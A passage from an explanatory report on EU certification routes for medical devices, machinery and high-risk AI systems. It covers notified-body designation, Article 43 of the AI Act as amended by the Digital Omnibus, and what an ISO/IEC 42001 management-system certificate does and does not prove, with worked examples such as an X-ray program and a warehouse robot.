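- The Commission could set the level and structure of their fees, and small manufacturers would pay less.

The Commission would oversee notified bodies more closely, even though those bodies would check manufacturers less closely. The full reassessment of notified bodies every five years would end, but joint teams would take part in monitoring them at least every two years.

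Both sides of the debate have money at stake. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that routine sampling of files and fixed recertification take up time that notified bodies could spend on companies with poor records and devices that raise concerns. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from July 2026, reports that notified bodies sent an open letter opposing the reform. The association, which represents Germany's TÜV companies, warns that inspectors would often discover defects only after someone had suspected a problem or been hurt. It also says the reform threatens the notified bodies' finances.

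The PIP case supports the notified bodies' position on unannounced visits, because audits made only for cause would miss a manufacturer that hides its fraud well. Unannounced visits every five years might also have taken a long time to uncover the industrial silicone, but PIP could not have known when to hide it. The manufacturers have a better case on recertification. A notified body will probably learn more from studying reports of wheelchairs breaking than from rereading an unchanged wheelchair file every five years.

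The Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the matter urgent and saw no viable alternatives. Its call for evidence drew 427 valid submissions, including 260 from companies and business associations, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. The respondents' broad support for simplification is therefore good evidence of what manufacturers want, but little evidence of whether patients would accept fewer checks.

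The proposal is not yet law, and none of its changes can apply until the Parliament and the member states agree on a single text. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text but added some changes. *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, published by Redacción Médica on 25 November 2026, reported that the Parliament would vote in December.

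### The lighter route for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for machinery and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must follow it from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of safety equipment.

A certifier that wants to assess machinery also applies to its national notifying authority, but the procedure follows the general pattern of EU product law. The government can let the national accreditation body assess the applicant and monitor it afterwards. If the applicant has a suitable accreditation certificate, it submits that as evidence of its competence, and the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object. They have two months if it relies on other documents. There is no joint assessment team. If Calder's Dublin company had the right accreditation, it could probably become a notified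 body for machinery much sooner than for medical devices.

Once notified, the body would use one or more of the assessment procedures, known as modules, in the Regulation's annexes. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists these modules.

| Procedure | What the notified body does | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal production control | Nothing | The whole assessment |
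| EU type-examination, then conformity to type | Examines the design and a specimen | Making sure that every later machine matches the specimen |
| Full quality assurance | Approves and monitors the quality system for design, production and testing | Checking individual machines under that system |
| Unit verification | Examines and tests each machine | Building and documenting the machine |

Unit verification suits a one-off factory line more than a mass-produced robot, for which type-examination is the better fit. For most machinery, the manufacturer can use internal production control instead of the three procedures that involve a notified body.

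Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions. Part B covers machines such as certain saws and presses, which manufacturers can still assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of machines in the six Part A categories must always use a notified body. These categories include vehicle servicing lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*.

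Two of the six categories concern machine learning. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The second is machinery with such a system built in, where the manufacturer has not sold the system separately. In that case the notified body must assess only the learned safety system, and the manufacturer can assess the rest of the machine unless another rule applies. The category depends on what the software does, so a model that plans a robot's route to save electricity doesn't trigger the rule, but one that decides when the robot must stop for a person may.

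The law is unclear on whether a model counts as "self-evolving" if its maker stops training it before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because training is itself a form of evolution and its effects appear when the machine is running. On this reading, most machine-learning components that perform a safety function would need assessment by a notified body. A manufacturer could reply that a model isn't evolving if its parameters never change after delivery. That reading arguably fits the wording better, but Cristal's better serves the purpose of the rule, since a fixed model can also fail in ways its maker did not foresee. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, the manufacturers who gain most from the narrow reading will decide for themselves whether they need outside assessment.

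### A diagnostic program and a warehouse robot

Suppose the X-ray company from Calder's audit wants to sell its program in the EU, and another company wants to sell a warehouse robot there that uses cameras and a trained model to stop when it detects a person. Leaving aside the AI Act, which has its own rules for such products, each must follow the law of its sector.

The X-ray company first works out the program's risk class. Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally at least class IIa, the second lowest of four. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that looks for lung cancer could therefore be class IIb or III. If the company and its notified body disagree about the class, the national medical device authority decides.

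All three of these classes require a notified body designated for this kind of software. An accredited certificate for the company's AI management system would not remove that requirement. The body audits the company's quality system and, if the program is in class III, examines that program's own technical file. For class IIb, it may begin with one representative device from each group of similar products, so it might read the file for the company's bone-fracture program before the one for lung cancer. Its sampling plan must still cover every device before the certificate expires.

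The notified body checks whether the clinical evidence supports the company's claims. If it needs more evidence, it can run tests itself or tell the company to run them. It doesn't always have to try the program on X-rays of its own choosing, so it may rely heavily on studies that the company designed. The body can also require further studies after the program goes on sale, or limit the certificate to certain patients. For example, it could exclude children if the company had tested the program almost entirely on adults.

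The Commission's proposal would put some software into lower risk classes and have notified bodies examine fewer files. It would also sort changes to a certified device into those that need approval, those that the manufacturer only has to report and those that it can make freely. A manufacturer and its notified body could agree in advance on a plan for such changes. That would suit a manufacturer that retrains its software every few months, but only if the plan states how much the software's accuracy may vary before the notified body must review it again.

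Whether the robot needs a notified body depends on which part keeps people safe. If the camera system stops the robot and counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it. A specialist firm that sells the camera system as a separate safety component must arrange that assessment, but if the robot's manufacturer builds the system itself, the manufacturer must arrange it. If the model only recognises parcels and a conventional laser scanner stops the robot when somebody steps into its path, the machine-learning rule doesn't apply, and the manufacturer can probably assess the whole robot without a notified body.

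Changes after sale can shift these responsibilities. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Regulation defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. If the warehouse owner retrains the camera system to ignore mannequins in a clothing store, the owner may have to check whether it still recognises a person who isn't moving.

### What each route screens well and badly

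The medical route is good at exposing conflicts of interest and thin staffing, because experts from other countries read the applicant's records and visit its offices. Authorities also re-examine finished assessments, which helps them find poor judgement. But the requirements include little about AI. Annex VII requires specific qualification criteria for reviewers of software and of functional safety, but has no separate entry for machine learning. An engineer who spent two years testing conventional imaging software might meet the formal experience requirement for reviewing the X-ray program. Reviewers must also have appropriate knowledge of the devices they assess, so a strict authority could demand more, but it would need its own machine-learning experts to judge whether reviewers had that knowledge.

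The lighter procedure for machinery admits competent certifiers quickly and works best where testing one specimen reveals the main dangers. An engineer can measure how fast a press stops, and the next press of the same design should behave much the same. A learned safety function is harder to test this way. A robot may stop for every engineer who walks across a test hall but fail to recognise a worker kneeling behind a pallet. Whether a notified body tests for this depends on its staff's skills, and usually a single national accreditation body checks those skills, without visiting experts. The larger gap comes earlier, because a manufacturer that decides its model isn't "self-evolving" may never involve a notified body.

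A manufacturer could also repeat PIP's fraud with software by showing the notified body one model and selling another. Type-examination for machinery is especially exposed to this because it leaves production to the manufacturer. A model is easier to check than silicone, because the notified body can record a digital fingerprint of the file it examined. An inspector can later compare that fingerprint with one taken from the copy running in a hospital or warehouse. The comparison takes seconds, but someone still has to do it, and every approved update needs a new fingerprint.

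## Who may certify a high-risk AI system in the European Union?

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will assess their own systems. A company whose software ranks job applicants, marks exams or scores loan applications does not have to involve a notified body. The AI Act requires outside assessment mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that already needed a notified body under existing product laws.

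The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also rewrote part of Article 43, which determines who assesses each system.

### The route through Article 43

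Once a provider knows that its system is high-risk, it can find the right procedure by asking three questions:

1. Does one of the eleven product laws in Section A of Annex I cover the system? They include the laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. If so, the provider follows that law's own procedure, even if Annex III also lists the use.
2. If not, is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? The provider then needs a notified body (Annex VII), unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can write when standards are missing. In that case it may choose internal control (Annex VI) instead.
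3. Does the use fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III? The provider must use internal control.

The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises these routes, but its wording on regulated products predates the Omnibus.

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for a stadium, standards fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
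| Face recognition for a stadium, standards missing or partly applied | Annex VII | A notified body |
| CV-ranking software | Annex VI | The provider |
| Gas boiler with an AI safety component | The procedure for gas appliances, plus AI Act requirements | A notified body for gas appliances |
| Warehouse robot with an AI safety component | The procedure for machinery | A notified body for machinery or the manufacturer, depending on the component |

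### Face recognition

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as a football club using cameras to compare every face in the crowd with photographs of banned fans. It also covers emotion recognition and some systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. It does not cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as the software in a passport gate.

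The vendor can assess the system itself only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because those standards were delayed. If neither standards nor common specifications were available in December 2027, every vendor launching a new biometric system would need a notified body to assess it.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the vendor's quality management system and the AI system's technical file. It can ask for full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable means. If the system fails because of its training data, the vendor must retrain it before applying again.

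After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI system again. Retesting gives it much better evidence than an audit of procedures alone. But unlike medical device law, Annex VII does not provide for unannounced visits, so a dishonest vendor would have time to prepare.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the vendor can't pick a commercial certifier. Instead, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For these uses, that is normally the data protection authority.

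The Omnibus adds another exception for biometric systems that a vendor builds on a general-purpose AI model that it or its corporate group made, and for those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The vendor applies to the Commission, whose AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The vendor still pays that body directly but apparently doesn't choose it, and the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body performs badly.

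### CV screening

The ranking software offered to the hospital group falls under point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment, so its vendor must use internal control, regardless of how much of any standard it has applied. Annex VI requires the vendor to verify that its quality management system meets the Act, examine the technical file against the requirements for high-risk systems, and check that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that file. Vendors can also consult the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

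The same rule applies to the other uses in points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. No outsider has to read the file before these systems go on sale, although an authority can demand it later.

A vendor may conclude that its own system isn't high-risk. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that ranks applicants almost certainly would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

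A hospital that wants more assurance about a CV-screening system can't get a notified body's certificate under the Act. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for the types of system a notified body may assess. The list has three codes for biometric systems and none for hiring, so no certifier can currently become a notified body for CV screening. Certifiers can still sell voluntary certificates, but these don't replace the vendor's own assessment.

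The Commission can extend Annex VII to hiring and the other self-assessed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity test could become circular, because notified bodies have little reason to hire specialists in employment software until the law creates work for them.

Another weakness of internal control, according to Jacobs and colleagues, is that the provider assesses its quality system and monitoring plan only once. A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, but an unmodified system may still get worse as the pool of job applicants changes. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

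### A boiler, an X-ray program and a robot

Suppose a manufacturer fits a domestic gas boiler with a trained model that monitors the flame and shuts off the gas when combustion becomes unsafe. The model is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on gas appliances requires a third party to assess the boiler. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A model that learns the family's shower times only to save gas would normally fall outside this definition.

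A notified body must examine a specimen of any mass-produced boiler, and the manufacturer must also use one of four methods for checking production. The AI Act adds its own requirements to this procedure instead of creating a separate one. The manufacturer therefore deals with one notified body, which must understand both combustion and machine learning.

The X-ray program goes through the medical device procedure in the same way. The Commission's proposed reform of medical device law would also move these devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where sector law applies in place of almost all of the Act. The devices remain in Section A until the Parliament and the member states agree on that reform.

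The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B, so the warehouse robot's manufacturer follows the Machinery Regulation, including its special rule on self-evolving safety systems. The Commission must add AI requirements to that Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. But the Omnibus does not require the Commission to copy the AI Act's rules on notified bodies, so a certifier of robots may face less detailed scrutiny of its AI expertise than a certifier of boilers.

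### How a certifier becomes a notified body

Calder's Dublin company, which earlier considered certifying medical devices and machinery, could also apply under the AI Act. It would apply to the Irish notifying authority, and Ireland could have its national accreditation body assess the company, as it can for machinery.

According to *Article 29* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company's application describes the assessments it wants to carry out, the procedures it would use and the types of AI system it claims to understand. Accreditation is optional. If the company has a certificate from the national accreditation body, it includes the certificate in the application. Otherwise, it must supply enough documents for the authority to verify and monitor its compliance.

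Calder would use the new codes to state its scope. For the stadium cameras, it would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for machine learning that processes images and video. For the X-ray program, it would combine the same image code with the one for medical devices. The codes should stop a firm that knows only text analysis from certifying cameras. The single code for "other emerging AI technologies", which include AI agents, is much less informative because two firms with that code might have little expertise in common.

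The authority then checks the company against Article 31:

- **Legal status and security.** artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 31* requires a legal entity established in a member state, with suitable cybersecurity. A notified body may hold a vendor's training data, so a leak could do serious damage.
- **Independence.** Calder must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement.
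- **Competence.** It needs permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements.
- **Insurance.** It must have appropriate liability insurance unless the state accepts liability or carries out the assessments itself.

The AI Act's competence rule is looser than the one for medical devices, which requires reviewers to have a relevant degree and four years' experience. The Act sets no minimum number of years. This makes sense in a field where a strong engineer may have only two years' experience with the latest models, but it leaves the standard of expertise largely to each national authority.

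Calder may subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees. It must check that the subcontractor meets Article 31 and tell the notifying authority. It remains fully responsible for the work and must keep the relevant records for five years after the subcontract ends. It also needs enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. A firm of former factory inspectors could therefore hire a laboratory to test a model, but it would still need an employee who could spot a badly designed test.

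If the Irish authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under the procedure reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, they have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate and two months if it doesn't, as for machinery. Calder can start work only if nobody objects. If somebody does, the Commission consults the countries involved and Calder, then decides whether the authorisation is justified.

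Under the AI Act, no team of foreign experts visits Calder first, as one would under medical device law. But the Commission has the final decision, whereas medical device law lets a country insist on its choice after hearing objections. Other countries receive only a file and have two weeks or two months to notice that Calder's AI specialists are weak, and they may not look closely.

### Losing a designation

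The notifying authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements. After hearing the body's side, it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The notified body then has ten days to tell its customers. The authority also assesses the effect on existing certificates and orders the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued.

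Other countries don't have to rely on the national authority's diligence. Under *Article 37*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. If it finds a failure, it asks the member state to act. If the member state doesn't, the Commission may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection firm in Dresden.

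If a notified body's designation is withdrawn, its sound certificates stay valid for nine months, much as they do for medical devices. Authorities can extend this period, but not beyond a year in total. The grace period helps customers only if another notified body has the expertise and time to take over.

Certificates normally last for up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the uses in Annex III. The notified body can renew a certificate for up to the same number of years after reassessing the system. It must act before the expiry date if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem in time.

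Under the amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notified body that breaks the rules on independence, competence, subcontracting or its operations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extends this to slightly larger firms. If Calder had a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine would be €60,000. A certification group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

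Providers can also be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover if they answer a notified body's request with false, incomplete or misleading information. This penalty is useful only if the auditor asks the right questions, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors never asked to see PIP's invoices.

### Gaps in the borrowed procedures

Before the Omnibus became law, Jacobs and colleagues mapped the assessment procedures that manufacturers could use for AI in regulated products. Their table shows which procedures, or combinations of procedures, manufacturers could choose for each product category in the AI Act and the Section A laws. The study examines legal texts, so it can expose gaps in the rules but can't measure how often certifiers miss faults.

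EU product law has eight standard assessment modules, lettered A to H, and the researchers found all of them somewhere in the table. Annex VII of the AI Act closely resembles a variant called H1, in which a notified body approves the quality system and examines the product's design. But H1 was available only for some lifts and cableway equipment. Several more common modules did not include an audit of the quality system:

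| Module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| B | Examination of a specimen or design |
| C | The manufacturer's own checks that production matches the approved type |
| F | Verification of the finished products |
| G | Verification of a single unit |

For example, a boiler manufacturer could combine modules B and F. The notified body would then check the specimen and the finished boilers, but not how the manufacturer chose its training data or planned to monitor the model in people's homes.

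Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-off examination is inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, so someone also has to check how the company detects and handles unexpected behaviour. The argument is clearly right for systems that change after sale. It also has some force for a fixed model. The boiler's model, for example, might perform well in the laboratory and then fail when the gas supplier starts blending in hydrogen.

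The Commission's first version of the Omnibus would have added the missing audit but removed the AI Act's special rules on examining the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues warned that where a product law relied on quality assurance alone, a notified body could then approve the company without testing its AI. The final text largely answers their criticism because it requires both the audit, with continuing surveillance, and the examination of the file.

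Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. But it also applies parts of Annex VII, which describe the work of a notified body, and doesn't explain who would do that work when no notified body is involved.

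### The old rules still decide what is high-risk

The Omnibus did not solve the other main problem Jacobs and colleagues identified. An AI safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Most of those laws classify products by the dangers lawmakers had in mind before anyone considered putting AI in the products.

EU law lets manufacturers assess the design of some boats for sheltered waters themselves, for example, but requires a notified body for larger boats meant for the open sea. If both carried the same AI system for avoiding collisions, it could be high-risk on the larger boat and not on the smaller one. This difference is reasonable if the smaller boat can do less harm, but much harder to defend if the AI makes that boat more dangerous than its designers assumed, because the classification does not reflect the added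 danger.

The gap is wider for custom-made medical devices. Only class III implants among them need a third-party assessment, even if other custom-made devices also belong to a high risk class. The AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to an AI safety component in any of those other devices. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the Omnibus left the underlying test in place.

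They also discuss products that need a notified body only if the manufacturer hasn't applied harmonised standards. On a literal reading, AI in such a product isn't high-risk when the manufacturer applies the standards, because no law then requires a third-party assessment. They reject this reading because Article 43 has a rule for these manufacturers that would be pointless if their systems were not high-risk. The preamble to the Omnibus supports them, since it describes products that contain a high-risk AI system and whose manufacturers rely on standards instead of a notified body.

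### Which accreditation standard fits

European Accreditation publishes a "preferred standard" for each assessment procedure. These non-binding choices help national authorities set the same requirements for certifiers. For Annex VII it prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, because the notified body examines the technical file as well as the quality system. A certifier accredited only for management systems would not have shown that it can assess the technical file.

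For AI in regulated products, European Accreditation prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for most modules. For module H, which covers full quality assurance, it often prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems. In those cases it also requires auditors to show they can make professional judgements about the product. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements suit AI well. They work for an accreditation body, which benefits when governments rely on accreditation, although they state that the views are their own. Even if the standards are suitable, a particular assessor may not understand neural networks.

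More specific rules may follow. *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, refers to a draft European standard on assessing AI, prEN 18285.

### Why reuse the product procedures at all?

If legislators had sent every AI safety component to a specialist AI certifier, the boiler manufacturer would have needed one certificate for the boiler and another for the model, possibly from firms that disagreed about who was responsible for the connection between them. The Commission had already set out to avoid such duplicate assessments in its 2020 White Paper on AI, the year before it proposed the Act.

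Another argument for a single assessor is safety. A model that recognises a dangerous flame 99% of the time may be excellent or useless, depending on how quickly gas builds up when it fails and whether a mechanical valve backs it up. A gas engineer can judge this better than someone who tests only models. The European Union presents the AI Act as complementing product laws because it covers risks those laws mostly leave out, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. Manufacturers can deal with these risks within their existing quality and risk management systems.

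These are good reasons for letting the boiler's certifier assess its AI, but they don't justify using a rule written for boilers without AI to determine whether the AI needs an outside assessment. Legislators could keep a single notified body for each product and still add a separate test for when AI makes an outside assessment necessary.

The Omnibus relies more heavily on product law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip AI Act requirements because a product law already protects people at least as well. How strict this condition is in practice will depend largely on how the Commission compares general duties, such as designing a safe boiler, with specific ones, such as examining training data for errors.

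### Deadlines for existing notified bodies

Notified bodies for boilers, toys or medical devices can use documents from their existing designations to support an application under the AI Act, and one AI Act designation covers all the Section A laws for which they are already notified. The Omnibus also creates a single application with a unified assessment for bodies seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law. This option exists only where the product law provides for it, so a toy certifier may have to wait for a change in toy law to use it.

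They may also assess high-risk AI before they have an AI Act designation, provided their existing notification already involved checks of their independence, integrity and competence, including their staff's knowledge of AI. Some will find it difficult to prove that this knowledge was checked. An authority that approved a boiler certifier in 2018, for example, probably didn't ask about machine learning.

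These bodies must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, but the law is unclear about whether their temporary power ends then. Its preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would expire in January 2028, six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, when manufacturers would need it most. The article sets a deadline only for the application and doesn't clearly end the power. A cautious notified body will apply early, and a manufacturer planning a launch in August 2028 has good reason to ask whether its certifier has applied.

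Demand may rise more slowly than these dates suggest. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same type and model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. This spares notified bodies a sudden rush, but some older systems could stay on sale for years without anyone checking them against the Act. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

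### Who has been designated so far

A certifier can't apply until its country has a working notifying authority. The rules on notification have applied since August 2025, but many governments were late. A survey by artificialintelligenceact.eu on 17 June 2026 classed the status of national authorities as clear in nine member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. The survey covered both notifying and market surveillance authorities, so a country classed as partly clear might have had only one kind. Austria, for instance, had appointed neither. The ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* introduces a database for tracking the appointments.

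*Notification*, from Germany's federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur), explains that the country's existing notifying authorities for each product sector will also take on the AI Act, unless the government or the law implementing the Act provides otherwise. The agency already notifies certifiers of radio equipment, so it will also handle those that want to assess AI in radio equipment. Germany therefore doesn't need to create a new authority for each sector, but officials who know radio interference will now have to judge certifiers' expertise in machine learning.

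Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for medical devices with AI. Such delays affect the notified bodies and then manufacturers. Slow designation also caused a shortage of notified bodies for medical devices after 2021.

The Commission must publish and update a list of the bodies notified under the AI Act, with their identification numbers and the activities they may carry out. Buyers should check that list rather than a certifier's own website, because a firm notified for toys or boilers can truthfully call itself a notified body without being designated under the AI Act.

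## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove, and who may issue one?

Few companies will need a notified body's certificate under the AI Act, but any company can already buy a certificate for the way it manages AI. These certificates are usually based on ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard published in December 2023. Both accredited certifiers and firms that nobody has checked can issue them.

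### What the standard asks of a company

ISO (2025) defines an AI management system as the policies, objectives and processes an organisation has for providing, developing or using AI. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists the main areas as leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. At the company that makes X-ray software, for example, directors would approve an AI policy and staff would assess how the software could harm patients. Someone would have to approve new training images, and the company would audit itself and its managers would review the results.

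An annex to the standard lists controls, such as checks on data quality. The company decides which controls it needs based on its risks, and records them in a "statement of applicability". It also sets most of its own targets. For example, the standard can require a company to decide how many tumours its software may miss, but doesn't specify the number.

### How the audit works

The procedure comes mostly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces most of the standard's requirements in the checklist it uses to assess certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

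In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents, work out how the system is supposed to operate and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage two, they check whether staff follow the company's policies and procedures. They interview people, watch them work and read records.

The auditors examine only a sample. If the X-ray company released twelve updates last year, they might pick four and ask who approved each one, which tests it passed and how any complaints were handled. They might find that one update went out without the test on images from portable scanners. But they could miss the same fault in the other eight. At the closing meeting, they must warn the company that sampling leaves some uncertainty.

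The company must correct any major fault before it gets the certificate. For a minor fault, it needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. If the certifier can't confirm within six months of stage two that the company has fixed a major fault, the certifier must repeat stage two.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole management system but must look at earlier faults, complaints, internal audits and recent changes. In the third year they audit the whole system again. The certifier agrees the dates with the company in advance. It may also visit at short notice or unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, but unlike a notified body for medical devices, it has no general duty to make unannounced visits.

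### What the certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may read the company's test reports and question the engineers who wrote them, but isn't required to run the model, for example by giving it a set of X-rays and counting its mistakes.

The auditors might not see the code or the training data. Before the audit, the company states which sensitive material it will withhold, and the certifier decides whether it can do the audit without it. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead until the company grants access.

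The certificate is also weak evidence of legal compliance. Auditors consider whether the management system can help the company meet its legal obligations, but NABCB's checklist includes the reminder that this is "not a legal compliance audit". The certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a European standard cited in the Official Journal. Accreditation also does not make a certifier a notified body. BSI, the British certifier and standards body, has had to seek that status separately.

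The certificate can still contribute to a product assessment. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for those who certify AI management systems, allows a product certifier to use the certificate as part of a wider scheme and avoid repeating checks. The certifier would still have to examine the product.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, including stricter limits on consultancy. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not outsource their audits to another firm.

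Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university level
- four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training in auditing and AI management systems
- recent supervised experience of ten audit days or three management system audits

One year is not much experience. A data protection officer could meet the requirement by working on AI projects for a year without ever training a model. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the client's technology and industry. For the X-ray company, the team would need to know about image recognition and healthcare as well as bias, data quality and machine learning. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

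Anyone who reviews the audit report must meet the same education and experience criteria as the auditors. This is a useful safeguard because a reviewer who understands machine learning is more likely to notice that test results for a new model are missing from the file. The person who makes the final decision can know less about the technology if someone else has reviewed the report.

Until the end of 2027, audit team leaders can use experience of information security audits in place of the experience of AI management audits that the standard otherwise requires. Few people could have led the early audits without this concession, but it means some teams may have a leader who is new to the subject.

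The rules on scope are meant to stop a company from certifying only its best-run department. The scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the auditors must check how the system depends on outside services. The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, and it must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A hospital that receives a company's certificate can therefore ask for that version and see which controls the company left out.

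### How many days an audit takes

The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an accredited American certifier, reproduces the baseline figures from ISO/IEC 42006. These are some of them, in auditor days:

| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer or provider | AI user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
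| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose the X-ray company has 300 employees. Sixty design, test or oversee its AI full time, and twenty in IT and security spend half their time supporting that work, which counts as ten more. Contractors add the equivalent of another five, for a total of 75.

The company is an AI producer because it is responsible for its software from design to deployment. The baseline for its first audit is therefore 11 auditor days, or five and a half days each for two auditors. If the certified scope also covered AI that the company uses in another role, the baseline would rise to 15 days.

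Audit time increases much more slowly than headcount. Assuming an eight-hour day, a producer with ten people gets four hours of audit time per person, while one with 175 people gets about 36 minutes per person. This difference is reasonable if everyone in a large company follows the same procedures. But headcount is a poor measure of potential harm, since a dozen engineers can run a model that millions of people use.

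The certifier can adjust the baseline. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to consider factors such as the company's complexity, its sites, the results of earlier audits and the risks of its products. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) has separate rules for surveillance, recertification and companies with several sites.

Certifiers can end up shortening audits routinely. In September 2024, European Accreditation considered a question about a certifier of IT service management, a different field, where audit time can be cut by at most 30%. The certifier's software produced that maximum cut in 95% of cases. In the example given, the reasons for shortening the audit added up to 70%, and the only reason for lengthening it, complex processes, was worth 10%. Subtracting the 10% still left a cut above the 30% limit, so the complexity made no difference to the result. A 30% cut would reduce the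 X-ray company's audit from 11 days to 7.7. An accreditation body can spot this pattern by comparing many of a certifier's calculations, but a client sees only its own.

### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

In Britain, the EU and the United States, a firm doesn't generally need permission to audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and sell it a certificate. *Accreditation bodies for ISO 42001*, a guide from the compliance software company Sprinto, says an accredited certifier "must" issue the certificate, which is sensible advice for buyers but not a general legal rule.

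| | Accredited | Unaccredited |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | A certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 | Any firm |
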